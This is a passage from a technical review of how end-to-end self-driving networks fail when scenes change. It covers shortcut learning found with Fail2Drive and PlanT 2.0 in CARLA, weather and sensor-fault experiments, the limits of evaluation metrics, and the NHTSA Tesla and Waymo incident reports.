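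A tester's logical scenario might list the road, the traffic and the position of the roadworks, but not the cones. If half the runs of each concrete scenario had cones, PlanT 2.0's result implies that every scenario would fail half the time. The listed parameters would then explain none of the variance in failures, and adding a yes-or-no parameter for the cones would explain all of it.

SimLingo, which has only a camera, fell less in this comparison, from 75.74 to 56.12. Gerstenecker and colleagues infer that TransFuser++ had memorised how CARLA's roadworks appear in LiDAR data. This is possible, but the two networks differ in much more than LiDAR. Running TransFuser++ with the sign visible only to the camera, then only to the LiDAR, would test this more directly.

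Unfamiliar obstacles were harder still. The harmonic means on these routes were 11.44 for HiP-AD, 11.73 for PlanT 2.0, 11.90 for SimLingo and 22.78 for TransFuser++. In one example, the obstacle is clearly visible in TransFuser++'s LiDAR data, but the network outputs no bounding box for it. A parked car at an unusual angle caused a smaller drop. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often assigned such a car the orientation that parked cars have in ordinary CARLA scenarios, but some of their runs still succeeded.

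### Shortcuts without images

PlanT 2.0 makes it possible to separate shortcut learning from vision, because it is trained by imitation like the end-to-end networks but takes a list of objects as input. Each vehicle, pedestrian or static object is a box with a position, orientation, size and speed. The list also includes the stopping lines for relevant red lights and stop signs, and the planner receives the speed limit and a simple road map. Cones and warning signs belong to the same class of static object, so PlanT 2.0 can distinguish them only by their boxes. Its success rate still fell by 31.8% on Fail2Drive, the largest relative drop of the seven models. Its training data included the same town, so unfamiliar roads don't explain the drop.

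In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) had already found many of their planner's shortcuts by editing its input and watching how the plan changed. PlanT 2.0 was strong by the usual measures, with a driving score of 92.4 on Bench2Drive. It correctly avoided ordinary roadworks in its own lane. When they moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, and then to the right of the planner's lane, it still planned to swerve as if its own lane were blocked. When they put the roadworks back in its lane and deleted the cones behind the sign, it planned to drive straight on.

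PlanT 2.0 also used the ego vehicle's heading as a cue. In four scenarios, an obstacle blocked the lane and oncoming traffic made it unsafe to pull out. The researchers rotated the ego vehicle in steps and recorded the planned speed. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving in all four scenarios, although the oncoming cars were still there. The expert planner that produced the training data turned out of its lane only when the road was clear. A turned vehicle in that data therefore always had a clear road, and PlanT 2.0 learned to proceed when the vehicle was turned.

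Another threshold appeared when a parked car pulled out. PlanT 2.0 correctly planned lower speeds as the ego vehicle got closer to the parked car, but at less than six metres it planned to drive at 36 km/h and would have hit it. CARLA times the parked car's movement according to the ego vehicle's speed. PlanT 2.0 had learned to recognise the arrangement of parked cars and brake before any of them moved, which delayed the parked car's movement and created a situation absent from the training data.

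Two further tests showed rigid behaviour in PlanT 2.0. Moving the ego vehicle closer to an obstacle did not make the model plan a sharper turn, and its planned path ran into the obstacle. Raising the speed limit from 50 to 100 and then 120 km/h, with a pedestrian crossing the road ahead, moved the planned stopping point closer to the pedestrian. PlanT 2.0 does not receive its own speed as an input, and it seems to use the speed limit as a proxy, so it plans for longer braking when the limit is higher.

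These tests mostly show individual situations, so they establish that the shortcuts exist but not how often they cause a crash. Most also record a plan for a single moment rather than a complete drive. Fail2Drive confirmed one of the shortcuts in closed loop: PlanT 2.0 made a full evasive manoeuvre around roadworks outside its lane, and another around a mailbox positioned like a cone on the centre line.

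The results weigh against short parameter lists but give fairly good support to parameters in general. A tester who recorded PlanT 2.0's whole input could account for its plans completely, but one who recorded only a few speeds and gaps would miss the cones. Any test that varied the distance finely enough would reveal the six-metre threshold. The car's heading could also be a parameter, since it is a number, but a tester who always starts the car parallel to its lane would see its effect only by accident.

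Even PlanT 2.0's own list is incomplete, since it omits fences. In a scenario where oncoming vehicles stray over the centre line, some rural roads have a fence on the right, and PlanT 2.0 repeatedly hit these fences while making room for the other vehicles.

Gerstenecker and colleagues expect most of these findings to apply to sensor-based networks in CARLA, because they attribute the shortcuts to the training data and the expert planner that produced it. According to *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026), TransFuser++ and SimLingo also learned from PDM-Lite, the planner that PlanT 2.0 imitated. But TransFuser++ came to depend on the warning sign and PlanT 2.0 on the cones, so networks trained on data from the same planner can still learn different shortcuts.

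### Changes that made little difference

Most changes in the braking category had small effects, which is good evidence that the networks had learned more than a fixed set of pictures. Gerstenecker and colleagues altered stop signs with textures that included snow and stickers, and three of the four models (HiP-AD, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0) performed as before. The PlanT 2.0 result is uninformative because the model receives the stopping line as input, so the textures could not have affected it. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of runs, mainly with the textures that covered most of the sign. It still responded to the signs but stopped too far before the line, which CARLA penalises.

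The networks had more trouble with animals that looked less like people. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to detect deer and zebras, which have long, visible legs, than pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD sometimes classified an upright animal as a pedestrian and put the bounding box around its legs, a mistake that is harmless for braking.

In another scenario class, a vehicle crosses a junction even though the ego vehicle has priority. CARLA normally uses an emergency vehicle for this, and SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had more collisions when an ordinary car did it instead. Both had apparently learned to expect this only from emergency vehicles, which PlanT 2.0 receives as a separate object class. A standard parameter for vehicle type would capture this failure.

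In the robustness category, which comes closest to the earlier example of a cone on the verge that makes a network change lanes, the average loss was only 4.4%, and HiP-AD improved slightly. SimLingo slowed down for roadworks beside its lane and prepared to move over, but it usually continued straight. Both SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10% slower when irrelevant objects were present. The effect was also small in Bulat and colleagues' test of fourteen roadside objects, where most planners passed every object cleanly. In CARLA, networks seem to fail to respond to unfamiliar obstacles more often than they respond needlessly to familiar ones.

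### Which changes a catalogue could specify

The scenario format could express almost any of these changes, but the official catalogues cover fewer of them. The table sorts the main changes by whether a tester could readily specify them from such a catalogue. "HM" is the harmonic mean.

| Change | Could a catalogue specify it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completely blocked road | Yes, by position and size | HM down 26.7% for TransFuser++ and 69.5% for PlanT 2.0 |
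| Pedestrians walking in the lane | Yes, by class, position and speed | SimLingo's HM down from 98.50 to 19.68 |
| Parked car at an odd angle | Yes, by orientation | Noticeable drop |
| Ordinary car instead of an emergency vehicle | Yes, by class | More collisions for SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 |
| Roadworks outside the lane | Yes, by position | Needless swerve by PlanT 2.0, slowing by SimLingo |
| Unfamiliar obstacle in the lane | Partly: size and position, but rarely the exact object | HM between 11 and 23 |
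| Snow or stickers on a stop sign | Partly, as dirt or poor visibility | Clear effect only on SimLingo |
| One sign or the cones missing from roadworks | No usual entry | HM of 0 for TransFuser++ without the sign and PlanT 2.0 without the cones |
| Road scene printed on a wall | No usual entry | HM of 0, but also with plain brick |

Some of the worst failures involve situations that a catalogue can describe in a few numbers, so the losses do not follow this division. A tester could have found those failures by blocking both lanes instead of one, which makes them failures of sampling. The missing cones are different, because a catalogue that records "roadworks, 40 metres ahead, blocking the lane" has the same values with or without the cones. Only this kind of failure shows that the usual parameters leave out something a network depends on.

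Scenario parameters can describe an unfamiliar obstacle only in part. A tester can record its length and width, but two objects with the same dimensions may affect a driving network quite differently. Fail2Drive does not isolate the effect of an object's identity, because its new obstacles also differ from the standard ones in shape, size and arrangement. A stricter experiment would put a familiar and an unfamiliar object of equal size in the same place.

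### Structure or appearance

Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the gap is primarily structural, meaning that the networks depend more on CARLA's familiar arrangements of objects than on textures. They note that many of the new obstacles come from the same source as CARLA's original objects and so have a similar visual style. The best support for their view comes from PlanT 2.0, which does not use sensor data but fails on the same unfamiliar obstacles as the sensor-based networks, so texture cannot be the reason for its failures.

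But the static objects in PlanT 2.0's training data came only from roadworks, so it never had to avoid any other kind. Its low score on unfamiliar obstacles may reflect this choice of training data rather than the fault that affects SimLingo. Objects from one source can also look very different from each other. The altered stop signs are a cleaner test of texture and did little harm, but they cover only one type of object with five alterations. The evidence favours structure as the main cause in CARLA but does not rule out appearance for particular objects and networks.

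CARLA's small stock of objects probably makes networks rely on shortcuts more than they would if trained on real driving data. In its standard scenarios, roadworks always come with the same cones and sign, and pedestrians appear only when the car will soon have to react to them. A network that treats a cone as a signal to change lanes is therefore almost never wrong during training. On real roads, cones also stand on verges, in closed lanes and on the backs of lorries, so the same shortcut would often fail in training, which would discourage it somewhat. Real driving data has regularities too, but their strength is unknown, and an experiment in CARLA cannot measure it. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation, and regard robustness there as necessary but not sufficient for the road.

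In one ablation, removing the road map from PlanT 2.0's input left its Bench2Drive score essentially unchanged, at 93.3 instead of 92.4. This suggests that the standard scenarios can be handled with little understanding, and that the planner has probably learned the scenarios themselves.

### Later networks on the same routes

Several newer networks score much higher on Fail2Drive, but the gap between scores on ordinary and changed routes remains. The table combines results from Gerstenecker and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues, and Ling and colleagues.

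| Model | Success, ordinary routes | Success, changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | 17.2% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 17.6% |
| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | 29.8% |
| SimLingo, retrained by Zhong and colleagues | 80.3% | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24.3% |
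| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21.1% |

The last six models lose an average of 21.9%, only slightly less than the 22.8% lost by the original seven. They succeed more often on the changed routes mainly because they drive better everywhere. BridgeDrive, the best of them, succeeds on 75.0% of the changed routes, which is below SimLingo's rate on the ordinary ones. BLUE is SimLingo with a small added network that decides when generating text is worthwhile. The added network raised the success rate on both kinds of route but left the relative drop almost the same.

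Retraining repaired some of SimLingo's failures more easily than others. The retrained model learned to stop for completely blocked roads, but when pieces were missing from the roadworks it succeeded on only 40% of routes, compared with 100% on the paired ordinary routes. It also became worse at ignoring irrelevant objects. Its harmonic mean in the robustness category fell from 86.8 to 80.7, and it succeeded on only 60% of routes with roadworks to the right of the road. Zhong and colleagues suspect that it had become too cautious near roadworks and ran out of time. General caution helped it stop for blocked roads but did not remove its dependence on particular cues.

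*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the driving networks unchanged and adds a system that uses a camera and LiDAR to estimate where objects are, how large they are and how they move. When a road is partly blocked, one routine calculates a path from the obstacle's dimensions and the free road around it, regardless of what the obstacle is. Another routine times merges and crossings. A small vision-language model proposes which routine to use.

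The version of the system developed without Fail2Drive provides the fair test. Over ordinary and changed routes together, it raised SimLingo's success rate from 67.2% to 80.0%, and that of AutoMoT, another vision-language driving network, from 64.0% to 82.0%. With a version also developed on Fail2Drive routes, the rates rose to 92.0% and 89.0%, but many of the routes were then no longer new to the system. SimLingo also received LiDAR data that it normally lacks, which may explain part of its improvement.

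Positions, sizes and speeds were therefore enough to prevent a large share of the failures. This supports using the quantities in a logical scenario to describe what a driver needs to know. It does not show that SimLingo responded to those quantities when it drove alone, and its results with altered roadworks suggest that it often did not.

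## Experiments that change light, weather and image quality but keep the scene

Rain, a low sun or a dirty lens can change the whole image that a network receives without moving any object. If the network then drives differently, a list of positions and speeds cannot explain why. Researchers have measured these effects using edited photographs, generated video and simulated sensor faults. Some changes increased the error of the planned path by only 1% or 2%, while others made cars leave the road.

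### Changing the images of a recorded scene

Comparing drives recorded in rain with drives recorded in dry weather mixes the effect of the rain with other differences. Drivers slow down in rain, fewer cyclists are out, and the recordings may come from different roads. Researchers avoid this problem by changing the images of a single recorded scene, which keeps θ and changes ν in the notation I = g(θ, ν). The road, the other road users and the human driver's path stay the same, so researchers can score the plans for the changed and original images in the same way.

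*GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a benchmark for driving models that contain a language model, defines the drop of a model f under a disturbance k as

D_k(f) = PDMS_clean(f) − PDMS_k(f)

where PDMS is NAVSIM's original score for a planned path. The disturbances include blur, noise and heavy JPEG compression. Filters like these cannot move a car, but they cannot make a road look wet either. For that, researchers use generative image editors, which follow written instructions. The researchers behind *CLAP* (2026), a method for tuning planners to particular stretches of road, asked for realistic rain and told the editor to keep the camera viewpoint, road geometry, lane markings and traffic consistent with the original. They applied the same weather to every camera view and reused the recorded position of the vehicle.

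### Ten versions of 2,304 scenes

Wang and colleagues used this design to build navdream, the benchmark they introduced in *The Constant Eye* in February 2026. They had the image model Flux redraw each of 2,304 scenes from NAVSIM's real driving data in ten styles: heavy rain, heavy snow, sunrise, sunset, light dust, dappled light, motion blur, digital noise, an old photograph and the toy-like look of a computer game. With three camera views per scene, this produced 69,120 images.

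They measured the plans with the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, which multiplies two parts:

EPDMS = (product of penalty terms) × (weighted average of quality terms)

The penalty terms cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and disobeying traffic lights. A zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. A penalty does not count if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. The quality terms cover time to collision, progress, lane keeping and two kinds of comfort.

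The researchers used 40% of the scenes and five of the styles to train comparison versions of the planners. They then tested every planner on the remaining scenes in the other five styles.

| Planner | Score, original images | Score, edited images | Drop | Drop after training on five other styles | Drop with a frozen general-purpose encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF (computes one path) | 84.5 | 76.0 | 10.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
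| DiffusionDrive (refines noisy paths) | 87.3 | 80.4 | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense (scores candidate paths) | 87.9 | 82.9 | 5.8% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

Multiplying the average penalty terms gives a rough estimate of how much of each planner's drop they explain. For LTF and DiffusionDrive, the penalties account for nearly the whole drop. LTF's plans left the drivable area in 12.5% of the edited cases and 7.6% of the originals, and in one snowy scene its path ran into the kerb. For GTRS-Dense, the penalties account for only about three fifths of the drop. Most of the rest comes from slower progress and less comfortable driving, and in one edited scene it planned almost no movement. Careful drivers also slow down in heavy snow, so part of this planner's loss may reflect reasonable caution.

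The off-road figures also give a lower limit on how many failures the scene itself cannot explain. Even if every scene in which LTF left the road on the original images also failed after editing, those scenes would account for only 7.6 of the 12.5 percentage points. The other 4.9 points, or 39% of the off-road plans on edited images, must come from scenes where LTF had originally stayed on the road. The same calculation gives at least 44% for DiffusionDrive and 47% for GTRS-Dense. The true shares could be higher, because some edits may have turned a bad plan into a good one, which the averages would hide. No parameter describing the road or the traffic could have predicted these failures, because all such parameters were the same in both versions.

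These shares apply to deliberately severe styles. In ordinary weather, scenes the planner fails anyway would make up more of the total. Difficult scenes also lowered the scores by more than the edits did. NAVSIM's harder test set includes 244 unedited real scenes, and the same three planners scored 18.7%, 21.4% and 9.8% lower on them than on its standard test set. Both comparisons depend on how hard the researchers made their tests, so they do not show which factor matters more on the road.

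### Freezing the image encoder

Wang and colleagues obtained the last column of the table by replacing each planner's image encoder with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images. They froze DINOv3 so that training on driving data could not alter it, and trained only the planning head and a small adapter between the two. These versions were trained without edited images, yet lost 1.0% or less. DiffusionDrive's plans left the drivable area in 5.0% of cases whether the images were original or edited.

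DINOv3 is much larger than the encoders it replaced, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that freezing helped. A further test used LTF with a smaller version of DINOv3, either frozen or fine-tuned on driving data. On edited images, the score dropped by 2.2% with the frozen encoder and by 7.5% with the fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning brought back much of the original drop. The fine-tuned version scored slightly higher on the standard test set (86.8 against 86.4), so someone choosing by that score would have picked the network that was less robust to the edits.

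Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lets the encoder specialise in textures and other peculiarities of the training data. This resembles the shortcuts found with cones and warning signs, but these cues are spread across the image and hard to name.

The frozen encoder barely helped with difficult scenes. LTF still scored 18.5% lower on the 244 hard scenes than on the standard set, compared with 18.7% lower without it. The drop was 18.0% for DiffusionDrive and 8.5% for GTRS-Dense. Sensitivity to appearance and difficulty with the scene seem to be largely separate weaknesses. Fixing a network's sensitivity to appearance leaves failures that scenario parameters can better describe.

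Flux could also have changed the scene itself, for example by shifting a kerb or adding a car. The recorded path would then no longer have been right for the edited image, and the planners with frozen encoders should have done worse too. They lost so little that such errors can explain only a small part of LTF's 10.1% drop, unless the errors mostly affected details that DINOv3 overlooks.

Some editing errors are still likely. In *Making the World React Realistically*, Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked a Flux model only to switch a vehicle's lights on or off, but the model also changed 4% to 15% of the bodywork outside the lamps, depending on the reference photograph. An error that repaints a door changes only the scene's appearance, but one that lights a brake lamp changes its meaning. Some of navdream's styles also remove information. The heavy-snow instruction specifies snow-covered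 ground, which can hide lane markings from a human driver too.

### Rain and darkness in generated video

A separate team, mostly at the self-driving company Waymo, generated whole videos instead of editing photographs. *Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a video model that takes a box for each road user, a road map, the ego vehicle's position and orientation, the sun's angle, and the weather. This input resembles a detailed concrete scenario with parameters for light and rain. The researchers could change the rain while keeping every box in place, then give the video to an end-to-end planner.

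They measured the planner's average displacement error, the mean distance between its planned path and the path the recorded vehicle took. The figures below cover the next five seconds.

| Change to the video | Error before | Error after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real video replaced by a generated copy | 0.755 m | 0.859 m | 13.9% |
| No rain changed to rain | 0.858 m | 0.874 m | 1.8% |
| Noon changed to midnight | 0.865 m | 0.876 m | 1.2% |
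| Road map removed from the video model's input | 0.859 m | 0.911 m | 6.0% |
| Boxes removed from the video model's input | 0.859 m | 1.122 m | 30.5% |

Without the boxes, the video model still draws traffic, but in different places, so the planner responds to a situation that the recorded driver never faced. The error rises about 17 times as much as it does with rain. Among the experiments on appearance, this one gives the strongest support to parameters for position and motion.

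Real drives in different conditions can also differ in traffic, so the experiments needed to hold traffic constant. The planner's error on real night drives was 0.737 metres, slightly less than the 0.755 metres for all drives, probably because there is less traffic at night. When the traffic stayed the same, darkness made the error slightly larger. On real rainy drives the error was 0.854 metres, 13% above the figure for all drives, but generated rain added only 1.8%. Differences in traffic may explain the gap. The generated rain may also have been too mild, since 128-by-128-pixel video cannot show fine droplets on a lens or small reflections on the road.

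Average displacement error also can't distinguish a plan that veers left of the recorded path from one that veers equally far to the right. The researchers therefore added a test that compares the plans directly. They sampled ten plans for the real video and ten for the generated one, then measured the distance between the two groups. They shuffled the 20 plans into two new groups 1,000 times, measuring the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produced a larger distance than the original grouping, they concluded that the planner had responded differently to the two videos.

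A perfect copy of the real video should pass this test in 95% of scenes. The generated copies passed in 69.6%, so the video model's imperfections alone changed the plans in many scenes. Adding rain reduced the pass rate to 69.3%, changing the time to midnight reduced it to 67.7%, and removing the boxes reduced it to 55.3%. The ranking matches that of the displacement errors, but the video model itself had a much larger effect than the rain.

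These small effects may not apply to other networks. The Waymo planner uses a pre-trained vision-language model whose vision encoder stayed frozen while the model was trained to drive. In navdream, freezing the encoder removed most of the sensitivity to appearance. A network whose encoder was trained on driving data could respond much more strongly to the same rain.

### Brake lights and turn signals

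An experiment on vehicle lights suggests that a good network should not ignore every change in appearance. Hu and colleagues built a closed-loop simulator in which the other vehicles react to the ego vehicle, turn on their brake lights when they plan to slow down sharply, and start their turn signals before they visibly move sideways. The researchers ran 288 difficult scenarios with and without these lights, keeping all other settings the same.

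The ego vehicle's path moved by more than 10 centimetres in 24.3% of the scenarios with Alpamayo 1.5 and in 21.5% with openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. The lights changed the images reaching Alpamayo in only 36% of the scenarios, because in the others no affected lamp was in view of its front camera. Where the images changed, the path moved in 67% of cases, by an average of 0.77 metres.

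These percentages imply that nearly all of Alpamayo's changed paths came from scenarios in which its images had changed. In the other scenarios, the two runs almost always stayed within 10 centimetres of each other, so random differences between runs are unlikely to explain the changed paths.

Some of this response is desirable. If two cars are travelling at the same speed, 30 metres apart, and the one in front starts to brake at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by only 27 centimetres in the first 0.3 seconds. That is hard to see from 30 metres away, but the brake lights are already on. A list of only speeds and gaps leaves out the brake lights. Similarly, the four parameters of the cut-in have the same values whether or not the other driver signals.

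Turn signals could also let a system react earlier than the reference driver in Regulation 157, who notices a cut-in only from the other car's sideways movement. A tester who treated every effect of an unlisted factor as a fault would penalise a network for using the signals. The lights are easy to add to a logical scenario as yes-or-no parameters, perhaps with the time they come on.

The experiment doesn't establish that the networks responded to what the lights mean. Hu and colleagues measured how far the paths moved, but not whether the new paths were safer. The lights also didn't always match the intended manoeuvre. When a separate vision-language model checked sample edits, it recognised 95.0% of the brake lights supposed to be on, but only 75.5% of those supposed to be off. It misread 19.5% of the turn signals. A useful control would be to light the wrong turn signal, or the brake lights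 of a car that is speeding up. If the path moved just as much and in the same direction, the network would be reacting to bright lamps and not to their meaning.

Hu and colleagues avoided the main problem with general image editors by pasting the edited pixels back only inside the lamps. This left more than 99.8% of the bodywork unchanged, so the lights are the most plausible cause of the different paths.

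### Dirty lenses, glare and failing sensors

Sensor faults also leave the traffic unchanged, and some harm driving far more than rain in generated video does. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) injected 24 kinds of fault into Baidu's Apollo, a modular system that combines cameras with LiDAR. For each kind, they generated 100 closed-loop scenarios and checked that Apollo drove safely without the fault. They then searched for versions of the fault that made Apollo collide, block another road user, break a traffic rule or fail to reach its destination. The table gives selected results, averaged over ten repetitions.

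| Camera fault | Scenarios with a violation, out of 100 | LiDAR fault | Scenarios with a violation, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 | Sensor tilted | 95.0 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
| Mud spots | 24.9 | Rain, snow or mud on the sensor | 85.8 |
| Snow on the lens | 22.6 | Strong light | 65.7 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 | Lost laser beams | 60.8 |
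| Dust on the lens | 1.8 | Internal circuit noise | 51.0 |
| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | | |

The search looked for the most harmful version of each fault, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary driving, but they do show how much the type of fault matters. Mist softens an image but leaves outlines visible, while a cracked lens destroys them. Colour shifts made Apollo misread traffic lights. A reddish tint caused it to mistake green lights for red and stop at the junction, and a yellowish tint caused it to mistake yellow lights for green and drive through.

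Even a broken lens caused violations in only about a third of the scenarios, mostly when nearby objects changed their motion. A tester would therefore need to vary the fault and the traffic together.

Tian and colleagues tried to reproduce some of the failures on a real vehicle running Apollo, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users. Covering parts of the lens with paper reproduced 60% of the selected failures, and scattering confetti on the lens reproduced 62%. Tilting the LiDAR reproduced 82%, and shining a bright light at the camera and LiDAR together reproduced 92%. These results suggest that the simulated faults had some practical relevance. However, Apollo's tolerance of camera faults may not carry over to an end-to-end network, because Apollo relies heavily on LiDAR to avoid obstacles and many end-to-end networks have only cameras.

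Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, tested end-to-end networks on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. They applied one randomly chosen fault per affected sensor to every frame of a route. The eight camera faults included mud, glare, noise, darkness, motion blur and a complete loss of the picture. The five LiDAR faults included blocked sections and false returns from dust. They compared existing ways of combining camera and LiDAR features with their own method, VG-SAF, which estimates how reliable each part of the input is and gives less weight to damaged areas.

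| Network | Driving score, camera fault | Driving score, LiDAR fault | Driving score, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights for both sensors | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

The comparison has no fault-free runs, so it does not show the full effect of a fault. TransFuser's score fell by 11.9 points when a camera fault was added to a LiDAR fault, and by 7.6 points when a LiDAR fault was added to a camera fault. Both differences are uncertain because its scores varied by about seven points between runs. TransFuser still completed between 77% and 89% of the average route, so its low scores come mainly from infractions.

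VG-SAF's advantage suggests that many of these failures were avoidable, because the undamaged input still contained enough information to drive better. The test used different routes and random seeds from training, and sometimes more severe damage, but the same kinds of fault. VG-SAF's advantage could be smaller with unfamiliar faults.

The type of fault also affected how TransFuser failed. Faults that altered the whole input, such as darkness or motion blur, tended to make it leave the road. In one dark run, it mistook gravel beside the carriageway for road and drove off at a bend. Local damage, such as mud on the lens, tended to lead to collisions. These observations come from individual replays without counts, but they give testers a reason to record the type of fault as well as its severity.

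Many faults are easy to describe with numbers, such as how often a camera drops frames, which *FaultGene* (2026) includes tests to vary. A patch of mud on the lens is harder because its effect depends on what it covers, so the same patch may be harmless over the sky but dangerous over a child. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) criticises earlier tests for damaging whole images or whole cameras, and instead damages chosen parts of the image. A logical scenario could include the patch's size and position, but a tester would have to vary them together with the child's position to find the dangerous combinations.

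### Scores that miss or exaggerate errors

Both navdream and *Drive&Gen* score plans in open loop. This keeps the comparison controlled, but the scores can differ greatly from performance on the road.

*Bridging Past and Future* (2025) tested its driving network, BridgeAD, with blank images in place of nuScenes recordings. The average path error rose from 0.59 to 2.76 metres, but the collision rate rose only from 0.09% to 1.83%. A car driving blind on a real street would collide far more often. The open-loop test misses this because most short paths in the recordings happen to hit nothing, and the network can base a plausible path on its own recent motion. When BridgeAD kept only the front camera, its path error rose by just 15% while its collision rate more than doubled, so a small change in average path error can hide a large relative change in collision rate.

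Adapting networks to disturbed images also affects path accuracy and collisions differently. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports tests of networks that adapted to such images as they received them. Across six models in severe fog, this recovered 57.6% of the lost path accuracy but removed only 23.3% of the added collisions.

Open-loop scores can also exaggerate errors. NAVSIM evaluates a four-second path as though the car would follow all of it, but a moving car replans several times in that period. If digital noise spoils one plan, the next may correct it. A lasting disturbance gives the network less chance to recover, and repeated small errors can carry the car into positions absent from the network's training data. A 10.1% drop in navdream could therefore correspond to a larger or smaller loss in closed loop.

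Closed-loop scores can also penalize caution as if it were failure. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes a version of the driving score that is multiplied by 0.70 for each slow-driving infraction, so three infractions reduce it by about two thirds, even if the network slowed down because of poor visibility in fog. Bench2Drive's comfort measure can instead reward a vehicle for not moving. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between that measure and the time a vehicle spends standing still, so a network that stopped in heavy snow and stayed still could get a very good comfort score.

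The surrounding traffic can also distort the result. Some closed-loop simulators replay the other vehicles' movements from a recorded real drive. If a network brakes earlier in the rain than the original driver did, a replayed car behind it cannot respond and may run into it. *AETHER* (2026), a test environment with reactive traffic, reports that evaluation with replayed traffic systematically attributes collisions to the tested planner that it did not cause.

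## Incidents on public roads

Experiments can test only the factors that researchers think to vary. Incidents on public roads can reveal others, because nobody chose the conditions in advance. In the United States, companies have to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and describe any defect that leads to a recall. These reports include failures that speeds and gaps would not have explained, but they rarely establish the cause.

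### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is probably the closest thing to an end-to-end driving network in wide use. It drives from camera images alone, with a human driver supervising. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area where glare, fog, airborne dust or a similar condition reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the agency wanted to know how well FSD detects and responds to such conditions, whether similar crashes had occurred, and what effect Tesla's updates might have.

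In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that can lead to a recall. The table compares the original investigation with the new stage, which the agency describes in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 9, with 6 more incidents to analyse |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
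| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Suspected defect | FSD does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | FSD does not detect that its vision is degraded and warn the driver appropriately |

The agency found that FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In additional crashes identified from Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

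Those additional crashes fit a logical scenario in which the ego vehicle approaches a slower or stationary vehicle in its own lane. The usual parameters are the two speeds, the distance between the vehicles and how hard the one in front brakes. They leave out the effect of sun, fog or dust on the camera image. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary car, starts braking half a second after recognising it, and brakes at 6 m/s². It needs 90 metres to stop. If the system recognises the car from 150 metres away in clear air, the ego vehicle stops in time. If dust cuts that distance to 60 metres, the ego vehicle hits the car at 19 m/s, although the listed parameters are the same in both cases.

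A tester had good reason to vary visibility. The Japanese framework includes glare and fog, both can be triggering conditions under ISO 21448, and Tesla's publicity did not exclude them. NHTSA later asked Tesla to account for public statements including a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that said "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

NHTSA asked that question in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 requests. The agency also asked for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. A tester could use these distances in a calculation like the one above, but they may be a poor guide to when an end-to-end network brakes, because a network can register an obstacle and barely respond to it, as Alpamayo-1.5 did in CARLA. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. By early December 2026, there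 was no sign that the investigation had closed or led to a recall.

The case is limited evidence about end-to-end networks because the fatal crash, on 28 November 2023, probably involved software older than FSD version 12. Tesla has described FSD's city driving as a single end-to-end network since that version, which reached customers widely in early 2024. NHTSA asked Tesla which version was running in each crash, but the agency's public summaries do not include the answers.

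The investigation has also shifted from how FSD drives to how it warns drivers. Several of the July requests concern the software that recognises degraded vision, including its error counts and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in its training data. The agency could establish that drivers received no useful warning without finding out why FSD failed to brake.

### A pickup that did not follow its tow truck

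Waymo, which runs driverless robotaxis, has described some of its failures more precisely, though in a different kind of system. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup truck backwards. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight ahead in a central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane on its right. A Waymo vehicle in that lane approached from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and injured nobody. Waymo updated the software in all 444 affected vehicles before it filed the recall.

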